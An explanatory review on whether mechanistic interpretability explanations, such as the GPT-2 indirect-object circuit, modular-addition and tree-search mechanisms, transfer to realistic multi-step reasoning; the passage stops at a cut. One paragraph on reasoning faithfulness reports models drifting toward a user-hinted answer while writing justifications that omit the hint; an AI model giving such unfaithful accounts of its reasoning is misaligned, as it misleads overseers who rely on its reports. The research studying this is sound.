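# Whether explanations of language models transfer from toy tasks to realistic reasoning and planning

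## What it means for an explanation to transfer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. A large language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token by passing vectors of numbers through a stack of layers. Developers choose how to train the model, but they do not write the rules it ends up following and usually do not know them. Researchers pick a behaviour, look for the parts of the model that produce it, and test their explanation by interfering with those parts. Most of this work has used small models and short, regular prompts. An explanation transfers if it still holds when researchers test it in a different setting from the one where they found it.

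The next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should be "Mary". Researchers have traced how GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, makes this single prediction. Some parts of the model detect that "John" has already appeared, others use that information to direct attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output.

Nobody has traced a model's work as a software agent from goal to working code in the way researchers have traced "Mary". In such a session, the model starts from a goal in ordinary prose, opens files, runs commands, writes code, and tries again when a test fails, and all of that text accumulates in its context. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, rates these tasks by how long a human expert would need, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) makes explicit. The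 agent itself may take more or less time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks of roughly 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because long tasks are scarce. METR (2026) counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more in a suite of 228. It has since added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

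The apple prompt is a toy task, meaning a task that researchers have simplified for study. They can use a small model or train one for the purpose, write the prompt from a fixed template in which only the names and objects change, and limit the answer to one token. A realistic task is one that users or agents encounter in practice, with free wording, many steps, a long context and often tools.

Researchers have good reasons to simplify tasks. A one-token answer lets them measure the model's behavior with a single number, the gap between its score for "Mary" and its score for "John". A fixed template keeps the second "John" at the same place in every prompt, so they can average over thousands of prompts. A small model makes exhaustive testing practical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the text), so testing every head at each of 15 positions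 takes 2,160 runs. Doing the same for a 10,000-token agent transcript would take 1.44 million runs, even in a model this small, and the transcript has no single right word to score.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have deliberately chosen tasks that are simple to define and study, which makes explaining models look easier than it is. They call this "Streetlight Interpretability" and say that attempts on arbitrary tasks have been less successful.

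*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) discusses 2023 work in which Hou and colleagues found something like a reasoning tree in the attention patterns of GPT-2 and LLaMA. The tasks were simple and synthetic, and Anwar and colleagues thought it unclear whether the finding would hold on unusual inputs or more complex problems. They also noted that researchers had accounted for 95% or more of the variance in a model's behaviour only on "highly toy problems" such as modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock.

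Although models have changed a great deal since 2024, *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, January 2026), a survey of how models reason in several steps, still lists reliance on toy models and synthetic data as a basic limit on what the field can conclude. Its example is grokking, a sudden shift from memorising answers to computing them, which can come long after a model has mastered its training examples. Most of the evidence that multi-step reasoning arises this way comes from small models trained from scratch on invented tasks. It is not yet known whether large models learn to reason this way from ordinary text.

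### Which tools show presence and which show use

Pan and colleagues also raise a concern about method. Real text is full of spurious cues, so a shortcut inside a model can look like reasoning, and a correlation between an internal state and a correct answer does not distinguish the two. It therefore matters whether a tool shows that information is present in a model or that the model uses it.

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update as

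h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads bring in from this and earlier positions, and f(l) is the output of its MLP, a block that processes each position separately. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a researcher can ask what each part contributed. A model's activations are the vectors it computes on the way to its output.

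Input attribution, which scores the words of the prompt by how much they influenced the output, falls outside this discussion. Saliency maps compute these scores with gradients. LIME varies the input slightly and fits a simple linear model to the results, while SHAP compares the output over many combinations of inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) points out that LIME and SHAP often treat inputs as independent when they are not, and that two classifiers of similar accuracy can yield quite different rankings on the same data. Even a correct ranking shows only which words mattered. On the apple prompt, it might pick out "Mary" and both occurrences of "John" without showing how the model used them to compute its output.

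A probe tests whether a model's internal activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers collect activations, label them (French text or not, for example) and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activation vector. If the classifier succeeds on new data, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues note that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

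To show that a model uses a component, a researcher has to intervene on it. In ablation, the researcher removes the component's contribution and checks whether the model performs worse. If the model can no longer answer "Mary" without a certain head, the head was necessary, at least under that way of removing it. Replacing an activation with zeros can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, so that it fails for reasons unrelated to the task. Replacing the activation with its average over many prompts is usually safer, but Rai and colleagues give a case where this fails too. If a component's activations lie around a circle, their average is the centre, a value the component never produces. Ablation can also make an important component look dispensable, because some models have backup components that become active only when the main one is removed.

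Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The textbook version has three runs:

1. The model reads "The capital city of France is" and answers "Paris". The researcher stores its activations.
2. The model reads "The capital city of Italy is" and answers "Rome".
3. The model reads the Italian prompt again, but with one component's activation taken from the French run.

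If copying a component from the French run into the Italian one shifts the answer towards "Paris", that component carries enough of the difference between the prompts to change the output. Copying in the other direction tests whether the component is necessary for "Paris". Researchers usually measure the shift using the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores a model gives each token before turning them into probabilities, because this cancels out anything that raises both answers equally. The method cannot detect what the two prompts share, so in this example, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, it cannot find the parts that determine that the answer is a city.

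Repeating such tests over many components yields a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out the task. One automatic method starts from the whole network and deletes connections one at a time, keeping only those whose removal hurts performance. The result shows which parts are connected, but someone still has to work out what each part does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities and rest on different interventions from one paper to the next, so two groups that report a circuit for the same task may have measured different things.

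Heads and neurons are awkward units for a circuit, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the original from the list. Its training penalises two things, the rebuilding error and the total size of the entries:

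loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f(h)‖₁

where h is the activation, ĥ the rebuilt version, f(h) the long list and λ the weight on sparsity. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the activations. If that direction stands for one recognisable concept, researchers call it a feature.

An active feature, like a successful probe, is evidence that information is present in the model, but the autoencoder loses some information when it reconstructs the model's activations. According to Sharkey and colleagues, inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data have one. A list of features found using one kind of text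 may therefore not transfer to another.

Transcoders extend the idea from states to computation. A transcoder uses sparse features to approximate an MLP layer's output from its input, so researchers can trace which features in one layer feed which features in the next. Tracing these connections for a single prompt produces an attribution graph, which shows which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the output. The graph describes only the transcoders' approximation of the model on that prompt. To test whether the original model works the same way, researchers suppress or swap the features in it.

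Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If adding a "refusal" vector makes a model decline a harmless request, then that direction can cause refusal, but the model may not rely on it when refusing without steering. To test whether it does, a researcher would remove the direction from the activations and check whether the model stops refusing requests it normally refuses.

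### Scoring a circuit

Circuit faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that a circuit keeps when researchers ablate everything outside it. A common way to calculate it is

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

where each term is a score on the task, such as the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John". "Full" is the intact model, "empty" the model with every component ablated, and "circuit" the model with only the circuit left running. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the empty one 0.5 and the circuit alone 3.3. Then faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. Subtracting the empty score matters, since otherwise a circuit with nothing in it would get 0.5 / 4.0, or 12.5%, for free. The result can also exceed 1. Some components push against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out may score 4.2 where the full model scores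 4.0, for a faithfulness of about 1.06.

A score of 0.8 depends on how the researcher ablates, since using zeros and using averages can give different scores for the same circuit. It is also an average, so half the prompts could score 1.2 and half 0.4. Sharkey and colleagues report that performance varies widely between prompts within a task, so a circuit can describe the average well but an individual case badly. The score also covers only the prompts used to calculate it.

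Reasoning faithfulness is the degree to which a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out on the way to an answer, reflects what actually produced the answer. Anwar and colleagues describe experiments in which models drifted towards an option that a user had hinted was correct and wrote plausible justifications that didn't mention the hint. Circuit faithfulness, despite the similar name, applies to a researcher's account of a model rather than the model's account of itself, and either kind of faithfulness can be high while the other is low.

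### Four kinds of transfer

An explanation that works on a toy task might carry over to reworded prompts, to other models, to longer tasks that contain the toy task, or to practical use. Researchers often use "generalisation" for any of these, but evidence for one is rarely evidence for another.

Rewording a task can move every position that its template held fixed, even though it sounds like the least demanding kind of transfer. For example, "John gave an apple to" might become "The person who got the apple from John was", and a reader would hardly notice a change of task. A related experiment suggests caution. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examined attention heads that seemed to have a clear role by the usual standards. Removing them did damage, a probe could read the relevant information from them, and restoring their activations within the same prompt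 repaired the damage. These results did not imply that the activations would carry the same computation into a different prompt. The method did detect internal states that other researchers had already shown to be portable, so an insensitive method alone does not explain the negative result. However, the evidence is limited to two forms of the task in the Qwen family of models, and the corresponding test on Llama was invalid.

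Testing whether an explanation transfers to another model requires deciding which parts of the two models count as the same, because nothing in training makes a given function settle in a particular head. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five possible criteria: the parts do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of weights. He tested the timing and depth criteria on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in Pythia models of four sizes (14 to 410 million parameters) with nine random seeds each. The heads emerged at a consistent time, after about 1,000 training steps, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance. Their depth varied much more. This result is closer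 to a best case than a typical one, because these heads are among the simplest, the models were small and shared the same training data, and Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they cause.

The evidence for larger models is mixed. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the internal representations of different models on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Similarity was 0.875 before the layers where a model settles on its answer and 0.274 after them. The paper concludes that findings about how models take in text should transfer, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably will not. This is a prediction from similarity scores, and the paper did not test it by transferring a circuit. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) fitted a map from one model's residual stream to another's on unlabelled prompts, then used it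 to transfer a refusal direction, a correctness direction and a sentiment probe between 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. How well these transferred depended on which prompts were used to fit the map. Both papers can be right, since a direction is much smaller than a circuit, and a fitted map can translate between models whose representations are laid out differently. For models that are not transformers, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers have adapted steering and several other techniques "with varying success".

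A longer task can contain a toy task as one of its steps. An agent that has worked through 40,000 tokens of correspondence and now writes "I will send the invoice to" may well use the same name-copying heads that GPT-2 small used in the toy task. If so, the explanation has transferred, but it accounts for only one word. It doesn't explain why the agent decided to send an invoice, or to whom, because those decisions depend on everything before that word. The explanation may also fail even for that word, because the surrounding text gives the model an easier way to predict it. In addition, a toy task with a one-token answer needs only one pass through the layers, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning makes a pass for every token and reads its earlier output as input. A complete explanation of a single pass would therefore still leave out how the passes build on one another.

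An explanation has practical use if it helps someone build, check or repair a model. The standard Sharkey and colleagues propose is a fair comparison with other methods on real tasks that were not chosen to favor the tool, and they found that interpretability techniques had not been consistently useful in the few comparisons of that kind. An explanation can be true, hold under rewording, recur in a dozen models and still be less useful than reading the model's output. Conversely, an engineer can catch harmful requests with a probe that nobody understands, as long as its output correlates with harmfulness in the requests the model actually receives, and a steering vector can be useful without any circuit to explain it.

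## Proofs and small transformers trained on invented tasks

Theorists have proved results about what transformers of certain kinds can compute. Each result holds for every transformer of its kind, so nobody has to test whether it transfers from small models to large ones. To learn how a particular trained model computes something, researchers have to examine its internals, and they have had the most success with tiny models on tasks they invented.

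### What a single pass cannot do

Suppose five cups stand in a row and somebody reads out a long list of swaps. To work out where each cup ends up, a person updates the arrangement in their head after every swap. A transformer that has to answer immediately cannot do this for arbitrarily long lists, because it has a fixed number of layers. A longer list gives it more positions to process in parallel, but no more sequential steps.

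In complexity theory, TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. (A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count.) William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed earlier that a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass, as long as the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The cup problem is in NC1, a class whose circuits can grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. It is also as hard as any problem in NC1, so if TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can track the cups in one pass for lists of every length, whatever its weights.

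Some problems that look serial can be solved in parallel. A shallow circuit can compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s) by counting all the 1s at once, because their order doesn't matter, unlike the order of the cup swaps. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a fixed-depth transformer computing parity, although Pan and colleagues give it as an example of something such a transformer cannot compute.

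A model can overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps, because each token it writes becomes input to its next pass. If it writes the arrangement after every swap, it gets one pass per swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much this helps depending on the number of tokens written.

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
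|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About log n | Nothing outside L, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| About n | Every regular language, meaning anything a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, and at most the context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The positive results rely on a constructed transformer that simulates t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. The difficult part is retrieving what the transformer stored earlier, because attention produces averages, so a count of 3 may appear as 3/12 at the twelfth position and as 3/20 at the twentieth. The layer-norm hash solves this by taking the four numbers (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) for a count x at position i and rescaling them to unit length. At both positions the result points in the direction (3, 1, −3, −1), so attention can match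 the two. The construction needs an idealised form of attention and a slight generalisation of the usual normalisation. It proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

The extra power of a linear chain also depends on the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1, which was a standard conjecture when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow discusses OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts and highlights a proof of the unique games conjecture, a way to remove randomness from logarithmic-memory computation, and faster matrix multiplication. None of these separates TC0 from NC1, and neither does Anthropic's computer-checked proof in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠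 VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones and that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. The limit on the cup problem is therefore best read as conditional. For some harder problems, a weaker assumption is enough. Horn-clause satisfiability, which asks whether a set of simple if-then rules can all hold at once, is out of reach in one pass unless TC0 equals all of P.

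*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared the theory with trained models. Its main task is a version of the cups in which each token stands for one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and the model has to combine a list of them. Small transformers that had learned to write the running result after each item scored 100% on lists of up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced what the models had written with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy dropped to between 1.48% and 1.88%, close to the 1.67% expected from guessing.

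Models that wrote nothing before answering could follow only about the first 8 items of a list if they had two layers, the first 30 if they had four, and the first 110 if they had eight. These numbers exceed the layer counts because a layer can combine several neighbouring items at once.

Other results in the same study show that the proofs reveal little about what a model will learn. He and colleagues trained models to write only every second result, every third, and so on, and all of them stayed at chance. Four layers were enough to follow 30 items when training supplied the running result at every position, so a lack of depth can hardly explain the failure. On a related task that a shallow circuit can solve perfectly, models without a chain reached only 25% on the longest lists, because training did not find that circuit.

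The pattern continues in pretrained models. He and colleagues put the 60-rearrangement task into words, as rotations of an object, for Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B solved 62% of four-rotation problems with its full chain of thought, and no model solved more than 3% without one. Something other than the proven limit must be causing the failures without a chain of thought, because a model with dozens of layers should be able to do four lookups in a row. The models also did just as badly without a chain of thought on a task equivalent to addition modulo 60, which one pass can do in principle.

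### Modular addition as rotation

The usual example of describing a learned algorithm comes from modular addition. Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on this task and found that the model represents numbers as angles.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is a turn of w = 30°, and the number a sits at the angle wa. Adding hours then means adding angles, and the wrap-around takes care of itself because 360° is back at the start. To compute 9 + 7 mod 12, the algorithm goes through these steps:

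1. It converts each number to the cosine and sine of its angle. For 9, at 270°, these are 0 and −1. For 7, at 210°, they are −0.866 and −0.5.
2. It combines them using the angle-addition identities:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The first is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the second is 0.866 + 0 = 0.866, which are the cosine and sine of 120°, or four o'clock.
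3. It scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a+b−c)), which another identity expands into quantities it already has, cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

The score is 1 for c = 4, because 16 − 4 = 12 hours is a full turn. It is 0.866 for 3 and 5, and −1 for 10, which is on the opposite side of the dial. The algorithm chooses 4 because it has the highest score. It never forms the number 16 or subtracts 12 from it.

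A lead of 0.134 over the neighbouring answers is small, and with a modulus of 100 it would shrink to about 0.002. The network increases the lead by running the computation at several values of w and adding the scores. On the clock, a second copy at 150° per hour also gives 4 a score of 1, but it gives 3 and 5 a score of −0.866. The totals are now 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbours. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 2 and 6, with totals of 1, so the lead has grown from 0.134 to 1.

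The network first memorises its training sums and only later arrives at this method, a shift called grokking. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) recount that a researcher discovered grokking after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. They add that the model's internal complexity typically falls during the shift, as if it were replacing a long list of remembered answers with a compact rule.

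Few explanations of a neural network are as complete as the one for modular addition. It covers every possible input, and each line of algebra corresponds to something researchers can look for in the weights or activations. Researchers have since found related trigonometry in pretrained language models. But modular addition takes one operation and has a one-token answer, so studying it doesn't show how a model chains several steps together.

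### Finding a path through a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem that does require several steps. The transformer receives a list of a tree's edges, a goal and the root, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters in total. The researchers trained it on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes, with the edges shuffled so that their order would not reveal the answer. On 15,000 new trees, the model wrote the whole path correctly 99.7% of the time.

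The model writes the path one node at a time, but choosing the first node already takes several steps. Suppose the edges are 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 5→6 and 5→7, and the path must go from 1 to 7. Nothing at node 1 indicates whether to go to 2 or 3. The model solves this by working backwards from the goal.

For every edge, the first layer copies the start node into the end node's position, so the position for 7 now also contains 5. It also copies the goal into the last position of the prompt. A probe for whole edges at the end-node positions had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it. From the second layer on, each head finds the edge that ends at the current node and retrieves the node it starts from. The second layer goes from 7 to 5, the third from 5 to 2 and the fourth from 2 to 1. Node 1 is the start of the path and the node just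 below it is 2, so the model writes 2. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether the model uses these steps with causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. If the third layer's head delivers the node two levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that position. They made such swaps layer by layer, and the model kept close to 100% of its performance for paths of up to five edges.

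One would expect six layers to trace five steps, since the first layer is used for preparation. For longer paths, the model starts additional chains elsewhere in the prompt, using positions whose content it no longer needs, such as commas, as working memory. One of these positions may hold the stretch A→E→B while the last position holds B→C→G, traced back from the goal. Since both stretches contain B, the model can join them and jump up several levels at once. Replacing the contents of these spare positions made no difference for paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but it clearly hurt performance on longer paths.

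When even this is not enough, the model relies on a heuristic. The last two heads favour children of the current node that have children of their own, because a long path probably does not end at the next node. For every edge except those leaving the current node, the heads raise the score of the node where the edge starts and lower the score of the node where it ends. This lowers the score of a leaf elsewhere in the tree and leaves the score of an ordinary inner node about the same. A child of the current node avoids the reduction, so its score rises if it has children.

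The result fits the theory well. A model of fixed depth climbs a fixed number of levels, gets somewhat further by working in parallel, and then stops. But nobody could have derived the rest of the mechanism from the proofs, which are equally compatible with a search that starts at the root. The fallback also shows the risk of explaining a model from its easy cases. Backward chaining accounts for nearly everything the model does on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the last two heads no longer fit that description, and scrubbing them as if they did makes the model give wrong answers with high confidence.

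### Two-step inference and the ratio of facts

Every fact the tree model needs is in the prompt, but language models often have to combine facts they learned in training. For example, a model might have to combine "Ada's supervisor is Ben" and "Ben was born in Cork" to answer "Where was Ada's supervisor born?" The question leaves out Ben, the bridge entity that connects the two facts.

Wang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on symbolic facts of this kind. The training data contained stated facts, each a single link such as Ada to Ben, and some of the facts that can be inferred from two links. According to Pan and colleagues' summary, the models first memorised the data. They learned to infer two-step facts missing from the training set only through grokking, as a circuit that computes the answer gradually replaced one that had memorised it. Weight decay, a training penalty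 on large weights, contributes to this change by favouring the more efficient circuit.

How soon this happened depended on the ratio

φ = inferred facts / stated facts

in the training data. The likely reason is economy. Memorising takes more room with every additional inferred fact, whereas a circuit that looks up one link and then the next costs the same for a hundred conclusions as for a million. With a low ratio, memorising is cheap enough to persist.

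An invented world can have a high ratio of two-step conclusions to stated facts because the researcher chooses how many links each entity has. If 1,000 entities each have b links to others, there are 1,000 × b stated facts and up to 1,000 × b² two-step conclusions, so the ratio can be as high as b. A researcher who wants a ratio of 20 can give every entity 20 links. In ordinary text, many entities appear with only two or three facts attached, and many facts end in a date or a quantity from which nothing further follows, which limits the ratio.

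Abramov and colleagues (2025) tried to get the same effect with natural data. According to Pan and colleagues, Abramov and colleagues found that natural corpora often have too few connections to trigger the transition, so they added synthetic inferred facts until the ratio passed the necessary threshold. In one sense this is a success, because they used a quantity that Wang and colleagues had identified in a toy setting to decide what to change in a more natural one. But it is also evidence against the idea that language models pick up two-step inference from ordinary text in this way, because the transition needed data that was more like the toy data.

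Pan and colleagues cite other findings that complicate this picture. Ye and colleagues (2025) saw models generalise first to new questions like those in training and more slowly to questions from a different distribution, where the second step remained a bottleneck. Yao and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of data a model needs for k silent steps grows exponentially with k, although presenting easier examples first considerably reduces that amount. In large-scale pretraining, Li and colleagues (2025) found that different domains go through the transition at different times. A large model may therefore compute answers in one subject while still recalling memorised ones in another, which fits the mixture of silent inference and shortcuts that researchers see when they ask pretrained models two-step questions.

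### Carrying a running result, in writing or in hidden states

A model that writes out its steps does not need to fit them all into one pass, but it has to find its last result each time. Cabannes and colleagues (2024) studied this with a task in which a running value changes with every input:

s₁ = x₁, and then sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + b (mod m)

With b = 1, m = 50 and the inputs 3, 9 and 4, the values are 3, then 3 × 9 + 1 = 28, then 28 × 4 + 1 = 113, which wraps around to 13. A model with a chain of thought writes 3, 28, 13. Cabannes and colleagues found that it develops "iteration heads", attention heads that read the tokens the model has already written and carry the interim result forward to the next step. Pan and colleagues compare this to a recurrent network, which updates an internal memory at every step, except that here the memory is the text. The table above shows the need for this mechanism.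 The theorists showed that a transformer could use its own output as memory, and iteration heads are a learned example of this.

Some newer systems reason in hidden states instead of words. They feed a few vectors back into themselves before answering, which is faster but leaves no text to read. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) uses the same arithmetic task to examine what happens in those vectors. It studies CODI, a training method in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out the steps. The student instead produces a fixed number of "thought" vectors, six in the main experiments, and learns to match the teacher's internal state just before the answer. The model is again tiny, with three layers and two attention heads per layer.

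On problems with two steps, the model computes the intermediate value, s₂. Liang and Pan decoded it at all six thought positions, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. The last input goes directly to the answer position by a separate route and meets the intermediate value there.

Patching pointed to fewer positions than decoding did. Liang and Pan corrupted the second input, then restored the activations from a correct run at one position at a time. Restoring the marker that opens the thought sequence, after the second layer, brought accuracy back to 100%. In the earlier layers, restoring the first thought position recovered about 80% and the second about 70%. Restoring later positions recovered nothing, even though probes could decode s₂ perfectly there. From probes alone, one would have concluded that the model works on the intermediate value throughout.

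With three steps, both intermediate values still appear. With four or more steps, only the last one or two appear; Liang and Pan tested up to 31. Giving the model up to 20 thought vectors or up to seven layers did not make the missing values appear.

The modulus mattered even more. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply and the intermediate values disappeared from the thought positions. The difference arises because multiplication modulo 50 can erase information. When the factor is 10, for example, running values of 3 and 8 both become 31, since 81 wraps around to 31. Any factor that shares a divisor greater than 1 with 50 merges values in this way, and 29 of the 49 possible inputs do. With random inputs, the last step therefore has a 59% chance of merging values, and on average fewer than one step has passed since the latest merger. A model can often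 succeed with a rough summary of the early inputs and careful treatment of the last few. Modulo a prime, no two values merge, so the answer depends on the entire history.

To check that this was not specific to primes, Liang and Pan built a second task from arbitrary functions on a small set of states. They could set what fraction of the functions merged states and what fraction preserved them all. They found the same split, with the model keeping only the last intermediate value on long problems when the functions merged states and keeping none when the functions preserved them all.

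### The case for and against small models

The main argument for studying small models on invented tasks is that researchers know what a correct explanation would look like. Liang and Pan could tell that the later thought positions contained an unused copy of s₂ because they knew the value of s₂ for every prompt. In a conversation with a commercial chatbot, nobody knows which value should be at which position, so an unused copy would be hard to notice. Researchers can also change one property of a small model or its task and retrain it, as He and colleagues did with depth and Liang and Pan did with the modulus.

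Small models are also useful for testing interpretability methods. If a method cannot recover backward chaining from a model with six attention heads, there is little reason to trust it on a model with thousands. There are exceptions, such as sparse autoencoders, since a model trained only on 16-node trees may contain nothing for them to untangle. A method that works on the small model may still fail on the large one.

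The most serious objection is that the training data force the model to learn the algorithm. In a random tree with shuffled edges, the only way to know which child leads to the goal is to follow the edges, so any model that is right 99.7% of the time must be following them somehow. Brinkmann and colleagues discovered how, which could not have been predicted from the task alone. But ordinary text usually allows other methods. A model can often get the answer from familiar phrasing or from two names that tend to appear together, and training then gives it no incentive to learn the algorithm. On this view, a toy result shows that transformers can learn a mechanism, but not whether language models do.

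The small-model studies lend this objection considerable support. A seemingly minor change, from modulus 50 to 41, determined whether a model kept track of a late intermediate value or failed. A study that used only modulus 50 would have reported a mechanism that depended partly on that number. Abramov and colleagues had to reshape natural data before it produced the circuit at all. Liang and Pan respond by looking for the general condition behind such details. They ask whether each step preserves all the information, which can be asked of any sequential task, including real ones. So far they have tested this only on synthetic tasks, but they propose to test it on natural data next.

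A second objection concerns scale. Training on one task does not favor mechanisms that help only when thousands of tasks share the same weights, and a model with six heads has no room for them. Beckmann and Queloz argue that large language models run many mechanisms in parallel, including both compact rules and shallow heuristics. Small models can also combine strategies, as the tree model's fallback shows, but in that model the researchers could separate two or three strategies and say when each takes over. With hundreds of strategies, separating them becomes the main difficulty.

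Neither objection affects the proofs, but the proofs are also the least informative about any given model. The learned algorithms make it about as certain as anything in this field that transformers can chain facts backwards or store interim results in spare positions, but it is a conjecture that a large language model does so when it reads a logic puzzle. Brinkmann and colleagues hope that the patterns they found will help explain larger models, but they say it is unclear whether models trained on natural language would solve even this task in a similar way. Their analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. For other orders, they report preliminary signs of similar mechanisms with small differences, such as a different choice of spare positions.

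## Retesting circuits on reworded versions of a task

GPT-2 small learned to complete the apple prompt with "Mary" from ordinary text, and no researcher arranged its training so that only one algorithm would work. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They called the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave", and it has become the standard test case for research on circuits. They describe the algorithm in three steps:

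1. Find every name so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

Different heads handle each step. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. At the last word of the prompt, S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this record to reduce attention to both Johns. Name Mover Heads, also at the last word, then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The remaining heads include some that make the right answer less likely and backups that take over when researchers remove the main Name Movers.

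The S-Inhibition Heads pass on John's position more than his name. When Wang and colleagues gave the later heads a wrong position for the first "John" but the right name, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" had the higher logit. Scrambling the name and keeping the position lowered the difference only to 2.45.

Wang and colleagues built all their prompts from 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to", with the two names in either order. They filled the gaps with 100 first names and a short list of places and objects, each one token long. The full model preferred the right name on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit alone kept 87% of that difference.

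The templates also affected the score. To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its activation with its average over prompts that used the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurred twice but keeps whatever is constant in the template, such as the fact that a name should come next. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit chooses between the names while the rest of the model still supplies the sentence structure.

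Wang and colleagues also reported a test that their circuit failed. If the circuit contained everything the model uses for the task, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have a similar effect on both. It did for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets where the two results differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference.

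### A circuit that did better than its model

An easy way to test the three-step algorithm is to put a sentence about Mary having a good day before the one about John's gift. Both names then occur twice, so step 2 discards both, and the model should do no better than chance at choosing between them.

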